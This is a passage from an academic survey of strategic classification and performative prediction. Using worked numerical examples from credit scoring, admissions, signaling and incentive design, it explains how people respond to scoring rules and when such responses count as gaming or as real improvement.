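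Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay, but one scores 610 and the other, from a group with shorter credit histories, scores 590. The passive effect is this 20-point gap, and a lender that requires 600 rejects the second applicant. Now suppose both respond to the scoring. The first gains 15 points from being added to a parent's old credit card, while the second gains only 5 by other means. Their scores become 625 and 595, a gap of 30 points. An auditor using data from before the response would find a gap of only 20, and a designer who adjusted the formula to remove those 20 points would leave the other 10 in place.

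The effects may also offset each other. If the applicant with 590 had gained 15 points and the other 5, the gap would have fallen to 10. An auditor therefore cannot use the size of the passive effect to predict how large the total will be, or even whether it will grow.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits human decision-makers. A plaintiff with access to a model can run it on a population, compare the results by race, change an input and run it again. Nobody can rerun a manager's judgement. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities over 500 rounds. Such a test measures the passive effect well, but the résumés stay the same from one run to the next. Real applicants may rewrite theirs once they have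 some idea what the software rewards, and some can pay for help.

Datta and colleagues' measure also depends on a particular population. If one group changes a feature more than another does, the feature's association with the protected class changes, even if the program stays the same. An auditor would have to repeat the measurement after people had responded.

Most real datasets already include people's responses to earlier scores. American credit files, for example, reflect years of people opening, keeping and paying off accounts with their scores in mind. An audit of those files would include responses to earlier rules, mixed with differences unrelated to scoring, and would miss only the response to a new rule. To measure that response separately, researchers need data from before and after the rule changes, and a comparison group that the change did not affect.

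## Can a scoring rule stay accurate when people respond to it?

Before introducing a new rule, a designer has no data on how people will respond to it, but can try to predict their behaviour and choose a rule that will be accurate once they respond. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and change their features in response, have worked out some of the conditions under which this is possible.

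### The publish-and-respond game

Some early researchers on spam filters and similar defences treated the two sides as pure opponents, so that whatever one gained the other lost. This doesn't suit college admissions, where the college and a good applicant both gain from an acceptance. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) used a game in which the designer moves first and the other side responds. They applied it to spam filtering, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out a version for decisions about people:

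1. The designer publishes a classifier, knowing how much it costs people to change their features.
2. Each person finds the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth more than the change costs.
3. The designer applies the classifier to the changed features.

Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. To solve it, the designer works backwards, predicting what people would do under each possible rule and publishing the rule that gives the best decisions afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, a person with features $x$ presents

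$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,[\,v f(y) - c(x,y)\,]$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 if the classifier accepts features $y$ and 0 if it rejects them, $v$ is the value of acceptance, and $c(x,y)$ is the manipulation cost. The designer wants $f(\Delta(x))$ to equal $h(x)$, the correct decision, for as many people as possible. Since $h$ depends only on the original features, the model counts every change as gaming.

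Suppose a college's applicants have scores that range evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start at 0.6 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit, so a rise of 0.2 costs exactly as much as acceptance is worth. Anyone who starts within 0.2 of the cut-off will move up to it. If the college publishes a cut-off of 0.6, everyone from 0.4 upwards gets in, including unqualified people who make up 20 percent of all applicants. A cut-off of 0.7 lets in half as many of them. A cut-off of 0.8 accepts exactly those who began at 0.6 or above. (Someone at exactly 0.6 breaks even by moving. The example counts that person as moving, while Hardt and colleagues assume that people stay put when they are indifferent.)

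With the cut-off at 0.8, the college makes no mistakes, but half of the people it accepts had to spend something to reach the cut-off. Those who began between 0.6 and 0.8 spend 0.5 on average, and someone who began at 0.61 spends 0.95 to gain an acceptance worth 1. They were already qualified, and the spending only gets them recognised as such. The cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted is called the rule's social burden.

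The college also has to know the manipulation cost. If raising the score really costs 4 per unit, applicants can raise it by up to 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.8 admits unqualified people who began as low as 0.55. If it costs 10 per unit, they can raise it by only 0.1, and the college refuses qualified applicants who began between 0.6 and 0.7. If half of the applicants face a cost of 5 and the other half a cost of 10, the college will get at least 5 percent of its decisions wrong with any single cut-off.

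### When the designer can find the best rule

Finding a cut-off is easy when there is only one score. But most classifiers use several features, which people can change in many combinations. How hard it is to find the best rule then depends on the cost function.

Hardt and colleagues begin with a college that learns that students from homes with many books do better at school. If the college used this in admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, which is the difference between what the two collections cost. A cost function of this type is separable:

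$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same, and both measure how hard it is to have a given set of features. The maximum with zero means that nobody is rewarded for moving to features that are easier to have.

Separable costs make the designer's problem much simpler. A person who wants to be accepted will look for the lowest-priced set of features that the classifier accepts. If that price is $t$, the people who get in are those whose own features are already worth more than $t - v$. Nothing else about the rule affects who gets in, so the designer need only consider rules that accept everyone whose features have a price of at least $t$. An algorithm can take a sample of people whose correct decisions the designer knows, calculate how many mistakes each value of $t$ would cause after people had responded, and choose the value that causes the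 fewest.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, this method comes as close as the designer likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve. Its computing time grows polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The method works even where the line between qualified and unqualified people would be computationally hard to learn if nobody gamed the rule, because gaming blurs the fine detail that causes the difficulty.

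The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. Suppose a student's record shows hours of mathematics and hours of chess, an hour of either takes the same effort, and only mathematics matters for the degree. If the costs of changing a record are separable, a student with ten recorded hours of chess can swap them for ten of mathematics with no further effort, so the college can do no better than a cut-off on total hours. Costs may not be separable in practice, though, since people usually can't trade a qualification they have for one they lack.

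People may also have several ways to raise a score. A student might pay a tutor or study alone for longer, and will choose whichever costs less. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to cost functions that are the minimum of several separable ones, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. Any cost function on a finite population can be written this way, but it may need so many alternatives that the method becomes impractical.

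For general costs, they prove that calculating the best achievable accuracy to within a small margin, one that shrinks as the population grows, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. This holds even when the designer knows the correct decision for every person and the cost function is a metric, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and making it in several steps never lowers the total cost. The problem is hard because each set of features the designer accepts attracts people with similar features, some qualified and some not, and whether it is worth accepting depends on what else the rule accepts.

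*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum in strategic classification, meaning a rule that no small change would improve, takes more than polynomial time in general unless P = PLS. PLS is a class of problems that involve searching for solutions by small improvements.

Both hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular lender or college may have a much easier problem. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their cost estimates were fairly inaccurate. A hybrid of the two often did well with and without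 gaming. The reviews were real but the researchers modelled the gaming, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the cost function, but not whether spammers would respond as the model assumes.

### Why the best weight looks too low afterwards

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as what interest rate to charge or how large a scholarship to offer, so the designer has to choose how much weight to give the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that when people differ in how well they can game the score, the designer should give it less weight than the data will later seem to justify.

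Take a college that wants scholarships to match students' preparation $q$ but can see only their test scores. Each student also has a gaming ability $g$, which covers skill at test-taking and access to coaching. The scholarship rises by $w$ for every point of score, and the more it rises, the more students game:

$$\text{score} = q + w g, \qquad \text{scholarship} = w \times \text{score} + \text{constant}$$

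If preparation and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, and the college chooses the best constant, its average squared error is

$$L(w) = (1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first part is the error from responding too weakly to real differences in preparation. The second comes from rewarding differences in gaming ability, and it grows quickly as the weight rises, because a higher weight both causes more gaming and rewards it more. If every student gamed equally well, the second part would disappear, because the college could subtract the same amount from every score. This is why the cut-off of 0.8 worked perfectly when gaming was equally hard for all applicants.

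Before the college ties money to scores, students have no reason to game them, and a weight of 1 fits the data best. A naive college that uses this weight has an error of 1, the same as if it ignored the scores and gave everyone the same amount. If it then refits the weight to new data each year, the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, and settle at about 0.68. At this fixed point the error is 0.318, and the college has no reason to change the weight because the one already in use fits the data best.

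The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.289. The yearly updates brought the weight to 0.61, close to the best value, and then moved it away again.

A college at the fixed point can reduce its error by lowering its weight slightly, for example by 0.01. The old weight made the best use of the scores, so a small departure from it adds only about 0.0004 to the error. But students also game less, which makes the scores more informative and reduces the error by about 0.0064. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss.

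A college that has chosen a weight of 0.59 will find it hard to keep, because students game less at that weight and 0.74 then fits their scores best. If the college could switch to 0.74 without students noticing, its error would fall to 0.258. Once they noticed and responded, the error would rise to about 0.37, well above its level at 0.59. The college therefore has to commit to 0.59 even though 0.74 fits its latest data better.

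Not every designer can do this. Frankel and Kartik point out that a large search engine or a government may be able to, because people adjust to that one designer's rule. But a bank that gave credit information too little weight would lose out to banks that used it fully, and a college that gave SAT scores too little weight would lose high-scoring students to its competitors. They expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point, and improving on it would require a regulator or collusion between the competitors.

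In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9 percent. When preparation and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79 percent of the fixed-point weight, however easy gaming is. The gain can be much larger if the people who are best at gaming have the least of the target quality, as may happen when unscrupulous sellers of poor products buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, the fixed-point rule is hardly more accurate than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfectly accurate.

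The result also depends on what the designer wants. A college may care about what the model calls gaming ability if students who study well for a test also study well for a degree. Frankel and Kartik find that the advice to reduce the weight still holds if the college cares about this ability a little, but can reverse if it cares a lot. They also leave out the burden of gaming on students and consider only linear rules.

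### Stable models and good models

Colleges and lenders usually can't predict people's responses as exactly as these models require, so they wait until the score's accuracy falls, collect new data and retrain the scoring model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that retraining is the standard remedy when the data shift for any reason. Performative prediction is a theory of where retraining leads when the model itself causes the shift.

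Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, judge a model by its error on the data that result from using it. They call this its performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution map, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a person with data $z$. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk and corresponds to the solution of the publish-and-respond game. Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, because no other model better fits the data that the stable model produces. In the scholarship example, 0.59 is optimal and 0.68 is stable.

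Retraining can settle on a stable model that is much worse than the optimal one. For example, the college described earlier, whose applicants can each raise their scores by up to 0.2, might record scores to two decimal places and start with a cut-off of 0.60. It later learns which of the students it accepted were qualified. Those who began between 0.40 and 0.60 are bunched at exactly 0.60, and almost none of them is qualified, while everyone above 0.60 is. The college raises the cut-off to 0.61, and applicants then bunch at 0.61.

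This repeats each year, but as the cut-off rises, more qualified people also have to raise their scores to meet it, and they join the bunch. At 0.70 the bunch contains equal numbers of people who began just below 0.60 and just above it. Refusing them all would cause as many mistakes as accepting them all, so the college has no reason to raise the cut-off further. The unqualified people it keeps accepting make up 10 percent of applicants, although a jump to 0.80 would have removed every mistake. The college can't see this in its data, which come from applicants who were aiming at 0.70.

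Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes a little. For the error function, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises away from its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly its slope can change. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as much as the round before. If this ratio is one half, the changes at least halve every round, and after ten rounds they are less than a thousandth of their original size. Retraining therefore settles on a stable model when people respond weakly enough and the error function has a single, well-defined low point.

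The proof needs every one of its assumptions, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles when one is missing. In the simplest, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The outcome is then 1, so retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each prediction has a squared error of 1. Always predicting one half would reduce the error to 0.25, but retraining would never arrive at that prediction. A similar cycle could occur if a navigation system sent every driver down whichever of two roads it predicted would be faster. That road would jam, and the system would then send everyone down the other one.

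The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can sometimes converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. These changes didn't affect whether an applicant defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants' response was weak, including at some strengths where the theorem gives no guarantee, but failed to settle when it was strong.

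If the response is weak, a stable model must also be close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how quickly the error can change as a person's data change. When $\varepsilon$ is large, this bound allows the two models to be far apart.

Even the optimal model is optimal only in the sense of having the lowest prediction error. The mathematics of another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, about a biased coin, can also describe a lender. Suppose two groups of borrowers would default at rates of 30 and 70 percent if predictions had no effect. The lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, so predictions above 50 percent raise the true default rate and predictions below 50 percent lower it. Suppose each change is a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50 percent. The stable model predicts default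 rates of 25 and 75 percent, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts about 17 and 83 percent, while the actual rates are about 23 and 77 percent.

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, and they cause more of the risky borrowers to default. Its squared error is nevertheless slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because outcomes are easier to predict when default rates are further from 50 percent. A lender that wanted to be repaid, or cared about its borrowers, would need a measure of success other than squared error.

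### A simulation of retraining

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated 10,000 people to compare retraining with designing a rule that accounts for people's responses in advance. In the simulation, a policymaker wants to give each person the right amount of something and can observe three behaviours. The first is by far the best predictor of the right amount but also the easiest to change. The second is twice as hard to change as the first, and the third is four times as hard. For a random half of the people, every change is a tenth as hard as it is for the other half. The policymaker knows this but can't tell who is in which half.

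| Rule | Weight on first behaviour | Squared error on training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Ordinary regression gives the first behaviour a weight of 3, because that weight fits people who have no reason to change. People then change the behaviour for as long as the higher score is worth the effort. Those in the half who find it easier to change raise it by about 30 units, when it normally varies by about one unit from person to person. This adds about 90 to each of their scores, which is a squared error of about 8,100. Since half of the people do this, their errors alone bring the average squared error above 4,000.

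Retraining on the new data moves the weight to the other two behaviours, people change those instead, and the next retraining moves it back. The rules were still alternating after a thousand rounds. At each round the policymaker would have seen a low error on the training data and no sign that people were about to change their behaviour in response to the new rule.

The rule that anticipates the response is less accurate on the training data but more accurate in use. It cuts the weight on the first behaviour to about a tenth of what regression gives it and puts more weight on the second. LASSO, a common statistical technique that shrinks weights to avoid fitting noise, does not solve the problem because it drops the weaker predictors first and so keeps the behaviour that is easiest to change.

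The prediction is still poor with an error of 6.86, though that is far below 4,198. With these settings, a rule that ignored behaviour and gave everyone the same average amount would have an error of about 10. By anticipating the response, the policymaker keeps about a third of the possible improvement over that rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to show how much damage manipulation can do, so the error of 4,198 doesn't indicate how much accuracy real scores lose. They also gave the policymaker the correct distribution of costs, and warn that a rule built on wrong assumptions about the response could perform much worse. Their field experiment in Kenya tests the method on real people.

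Retraining also does much better if the policymaker keeps the old data. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) retrain on everything collected so far instead of only the latest round. The second rule is as bad as before, but the error falls to 10.11 for the third rule and 8.55 for the fourth, then settles at 7.19, only about 5 percent worse than the rule that anticipates the response. Anticipating the response helps in this simulation mostly because the policymaker avoids the first two rules, which matters a great deal if real loans depend on them.

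The appendix also includes a case in which manipulation improves predictions. When the people the policymaker wants to reward find it easier to change their behaviour, the change helps to identify them, and the error of ordinary regression falls from 24.62 in training to 20.47 in use. A rule that accounts for this lowers the error to 10.42. When the same people find it harder to change, the error of ordinary regression rises to 80.12. This agrees with Cofone and Strandburg's account of which features work well.

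### What the theory can offer a designer in 2026

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed Perdomo and colleagues' paper. Designers now have several methods for reaching a stable model, and these usually work quickly if the data respond smoothly to the model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and can make it converge faster than standard retraining ever could. This fits what happened in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation when the policymaker kept the old data.

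The optimal model is still much harder to find than a stable one. A designer can check whether a model is stable by using it, collecting the resulting data and seeing whether retraining changes the model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the designer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. Methods that improve a model step by step are sure to find the optimum only if performative risk has a simple bowl shape. Perdomo and colleagues show that it may not have this shape, even when retraining converges.

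Much therefore depends on what the designer knows about the response, the question around which Kehrenberg and colleagues organise their survey. A designer who can describe the response well enough to simulate it can test many rules on simulated people and put only the last one into use. One who can't must either learn by applying imperfect rules to real applicants or estimate the response from data and accept some error. A designer who only retrains makes the same kind of mistakes as one who experiments, but without planning to learn from them, so the usual objection to experimenting on applicants, that mistakes harm them, applies to retraining too.

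The standard theory also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first, so a lender that returned to an old rule would get the old data back. But real applicants who opened extra credit lines under one rule may still have them under the next, and students keep whatever they learned on a preparation course. Researchers have begun to study versions of the theory in which the past matters, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call "stateful".

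Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can help those students. If the help works, students predicted to drop out will graduate, so more effective help will make the predictions look less accurate. A district that retrained the model on these results without recording who had received help could conclude that those students had never been at risk, and stop helping others like them.

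## When is a response gaming, and when is it improvement?

### Education that teaches nothing

Many qualified applicants to the college with a cut-off of 0.8 had to pay to raise their scores without becoming better prepared. Economists had a theory of this kind of spending long before computer scientists studied it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) described a labour market in which employers can use education to identify productive workers, even if it teaches nothing. This can work when education is more expensive or takes more effort for less productive people.

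*Figure 16.3 Education as a Signal on the Job Market*, from a Macmillan textbook, gives an example in which each year of college costs a productive worker $25,000 and a less productive worker $50,000. Employers pay $125,000 extra to anyone with four years of college. Productive workers spend $100,000 to get this premium, while the others would have to spend $200,000 and so don't go.

If employers asked for only a two-year degree, less productive workers could also get the premium, at a cost of $100,000, and the degree would no longer distinguish the two groups. Nobody would take a six-year degree. A three-year degree would work as well as a four-year one and save each productive worker $25,000.

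Now suppose that half of all workers are productive, that the premium equals the extra amount they produce, and that college adds nothing to it. Without degrees, employers could not tell workers apart and would pay everyone half the premium, $62,500. With degrees, productive workers keep $25,000 of the premium after paying for college, and the others get none of it. Both groups are worse off, although employers now know who is productive. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor concludes from Spence's paper that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs. It is worth more if employers can use it to match people to jobs. The models in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* allow for this by giving workers different productivities in different jobs.

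These students are gaming, but their response also makes the degree informative, so an employer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to discourage it.

### Getting students to study

Real students can learn something at college, and a designer may be able to choose a rule that encourages them to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The activities produce features, and the designer sees only the features:

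$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big), \qquad H = \sum_i \beta_i F_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the effort spent on activity $j$, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature $i$. The function $f_i$ allows for diminishing returns. The designer chooses the weights $\beta_i$, and the person tries to get the highest score $H$.

Suppose a teacher grades students on an exam and homework, with weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_H$. An hour of study adds 2 points to the exam mark and 1 to the homework mark, while an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark and nothing to the exam mark. If we ignore diminishing returns, an hour of study adds $2\beta_E + \beta_H$ to the grade and an hour of copying adds $3\beta_H$, so students study only if the exam has the greater weight. If the exam counts for 60 percent of the grade, study adds 1.6 points an hour and copying adds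 1.2. If it counts for 40 percent, study adds 1.4 and copying adds 1.8.

Ignoring homework would not solve the teacher's problem if students can also cheat in the exam. Suppose an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 2.5 points to the exam mark. Students will cheat if only the exam counts and copy if only homework counts. But if the exam counts for 60 percent and homework for 40 percent, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the overall mark, while an hour of study adds 1.6 because it raises both marks. Study is the fastest way to raise the overall mark at any exam weight between one half and two thirds, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark alone.

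Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition is about whether the student can replace studying with something quicker. Matching the marks from an hour of study would take the student 48 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, or 68 minutes in total. If cheating added 4 points an hour, it would take only 30 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, and the student could use the remaining 10 minutes to raise the marks further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study at all.

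In general, the least effort that can replace one unit of activity $j$ is

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\,y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \ \text{ for every feature } i$$

$\kappa_j$ is never more than 1, because activity $j$ can replace itself. The designer can get people to put all their effort into activity $j$ if $\kappa_j = 1$, but can't get them to put any into it if $\kappa_j < 1$. A similar test applies to mixtures of activities.

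Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any reasonable rule induces the desired effort, then some linear rule, a weighted sum of the features, does too. A reasonable rule never lowers the score when a feature increases, and there is always some feature that would raise the score if increased. The proof uses the dual of the problem that defines $\kappa_j$, a companion problem that assigns a value to each feature. When no quicker replacement exists, these values lead to weights under which no other activity raises the score more than the desired one for the same effort. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but they don't affect whether such weights exist.

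Iowa's index is linear, but its threshold is not a reasonable rule in this sense, because a student gains nothing from scoring above 245. The example is still relevant to the index, since a student who learns algebra may raise both an ACT score and a grade average, whereas a trick for guessing multiple-choice answers raises only the ACT score.

The designer has to know how each activity affects each feature and decide which activities to encourage. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want to see three of them: more effective work, more teaching and harder work. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Even for a designer who knows all of this, finding the best mixture of activities that a rule can induce is NP-hard in general, though it becomes manageable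 when only a few activities are acceptable.

### Causes of the target quality

The teacher in the example knows that studying leads to learning and copying does not. Designers often lack this kind of knowledge. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that gives job applicants credit for contributing to open-source projects. In the company's data, people who contribute more are better engineers. Contributing may have made them better, or good engineers may contribute more. Applicants who learn about the rule will contribute more in either case, but they will become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

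Miller and colleagues therefore define gaming and improvement by cause and effect. People improve when they change something that causes the target quality, and they game when they change only features that do not cause it. For a whole population, the improvement that a rule $f$ induces is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

where $Y$ is the target quality. If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people game it, as long as the rest improve enough.

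A feature doesn't have to be a cause for its use to encourage improvement. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but exams can make students study. Miller and colleagues show this with a model that fits a company hiring by test score. Practice raises skill, skill raises the test score, and the company looks only at the score. Suppose an applicant who increases practice by $a$ and the score by $b$ pays

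$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \tfrac{5}{8}b^2$$

The middle term reduces the effort of raising the score when the applicant also practises more. If each extra point of score is worth 1, the applicant does best by raising the score by 1 and practice by one half, and skill also rises by one half. Without the middle term, the applicant would raise the score by other means and not practise at all. The designer has to know what causes the target quality and which changes people will find easiest.

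Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also discover causes. Suppose someone had such a method, and knew that two things were directly linked, such as open-source contributions and skill, but not which caused the other. The proof uses the method to find out:

1. Make skill the target quality, and describe people who can change their contributions for free but find any other change too expensive.
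2. Ask the method for a rule that raises average skill.
3. If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists and the method must find one. If skill causes contributions, no change in contributions can affect skill, and the method must report failure.

Repeating this for every linked pair shows which member of each pair causes the other. The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change in the cause would raise the average of the effect. This holds in many common models but not all. Correlations alone generally can't show the direction of cause, so a method that uses only correlations can't reliably encourage improvement.

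The result does not mean that the calculations are slow. Miller and colleagues say their findings "are not hardness results per se". A designer can run an experiment or use existing knowledge of what works, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher does. But plausible guesses can be wrong. Rewarding employees for punctuality sounds as if it should make them more productive, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it did not.

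### Which causes should a designer reward?

Even when a score rewards a feature that causes the outcome, people may change that feature in an undesirable way. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient at risk of heart disease. A better diet and statin drugs both lower the patient's cholesterol and therefore the real risk, so neither is gaming. But a doctor may prefer a change of diet, because drugs can have side effects.

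Suppose a health programme gives $w_D$ points for a unit of improvement in diet and $w_C$ for a unit reduction in cholesterol. A unit of better diet also lowers cholesterol by half a unit, so it earns $w_D + \tfrac{1}{2}w_C$, while a unit reduction through statins earns $w_C$. If both take the same effort, patients will choose diet only if $w_D$ is more than half of $w_C$. Now suppose that diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. A model built only to predict disease would give diet no weight, because diet adds no information once cholesterol is known, and patients would choose statins. The most accurate formula on past data would therefore encourage real improvement, but through statins rather than the better diet the doctor wants.

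Efthymiou and colleagues also study people who are unsure about the rule or about how features affect one another. These people prefer features that they expect to matter a lot and whose effect is more certain. A patient who doubts that diet will make much difference may choose the pill even if the programme gives diet a large weight.

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) asked when a designer should use only features that cause the outcome. In their example, a bank can observe applicants' income and education. Income affects whether they repay, while education is related to repayment only because both depend on social background. Suppose everyone with an income above $50,000 repays, everyone below $30,000 defaults, and repayment between the two depends on circumstances the bank can't see. The bank ignores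 education and requires an income of $50,000. If a loan is worth enough for applicants to raise their incomes by $20,000, everyone in the uncertain range reaches the threshold and repays, so the bank makes no mistakes.

The bank would still make no mistakes if applicants were willing to raise their incomes by $35,000, since anyone who reached $50,000 would repay. By contrast, the college with a cut-off of 0.8 admitted unqualified applicants when raising a score turned out to be easier than it had expected. The bank's rule fails if applicants can raise their incomes by only $10,000, because it rejects some who remain between $30,000 and $40,000 and would have repaid.

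When circumstances can affect repayment at any income, or people respond only a little, the bank faces a trade-off. It loses information if it ignores education, but risks large errors if it uses education and applicants start collecting qualifications to get the loan. Góis and colleagues separate these two sources of error mathematically, which helps to show when a rule based only on causes does better. They also show that applicants can be better off in the long run with a bank that anticipates their response, because someone who games their way into a loan may later default on it. In models where features have no effect on the outcome, by contrast, anticipating people's responses only burdens them. Góis and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how often real lenders meet these conditions.

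Many acts combine gaming and improvement, as SAT preparation may. Efthymiou and colleagues list opening new credit lines as an example of gaming, but they note that an extra credit card lowers the share of available credit a person uses, and so indirectly affects creditworthiness. The owner could use the extra card to pay a bill in a bad month, or could be tempted to borrow more. Whether opening the card counts as gaming depends on its average effect on repayment, which we can't learn from the credit score alone.

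### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Suppose an elite law firm interviews applicants over a round of golf because it prefers people from wealthy families, who are more likely to have grown up playing. A good lawyer from a poor family takes golf lessons at law school and gets the job. The lessons didn't improve the applicant's legal skill or give them the background the firm wanted, so the applicant gamed the interview. But the firm has hired a good lawyer whom it would otherwise have rejected for a bad reason.

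*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses this deliberately extreme story to argue that words like "gaming" and "cheating" can prejudge a case. Some law schools do teach golf, and a participant in a programme for women at Arizona State University called golf "an access issue". Researchers who describe the lessons as gaming and look for ways to discount them take the firm's side.

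Most models of strategic classification have two parties, the person and the designer. Laufer and colleagues add society, which may have its own view of what a test should reward. They ask whether a person passes the test, whether the person has what the designer wants, and whether the person has what society wants. In one of their cases, a good lawyer gets past a firm that does not want them. In another, an applicant with a weak record passes the same firm's interview by lying about their experience. The firm did not want either applicant, but only the liar leaves society with a worse lawyer.

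Designers can also act against society's interests with the cooperation of the people they evaluate. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges in which A grades rose from 15 percent of all letter grades in 1960 to 43 percent in 2009. Higher grades help students find jobs, and help colleges attract students and keep graduates happy enough to donate. But employers find it harder to tell which graduates did well. This harm would not show up in a model with only colleges and students, because neither is deceiving the other.

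People disagree about what society wants, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that society is not a single actor and that their model can't settle the ethical questions. An applicant who lies can always say that the test was unfair. Still, the word "gaming" tends to merge two questions that are better kept separate: whether golf lessons make someone a better lawyer, and whether it is wrong to take them. The first is a question of fact, and Miller and colleagues' definition is a good guide to it. The second depends partly on whether the firm had any right to test for golf.

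Some responses don't fit either category well. One tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect counts their past use of public services. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, cited by Kleinberg and Raghavan, argues that this may lead parents to avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of looking dangerous. If their children are no safer as a result, this is gaming under Miller and colleagues' definition. But the parents gain no unfair advantage, and they give up help their children may need.

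### When accuracy discourages good behaviour

Some designers want to change behaviour as well as predict it. Tax authorities hope that audits will deter people from hiding income, and insurers that monitor driving may hope that their customers will drive more safely. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, studied a model in which people respond to a rule by really changing what they do. Each person chooses whether to comply, for example by reporting all their income, and complying costs some people more than others. The designer sees only a noisy score, which tends to be higher for those who comply. A person for whom complying costs $c$ will do it if

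$$c \le r\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

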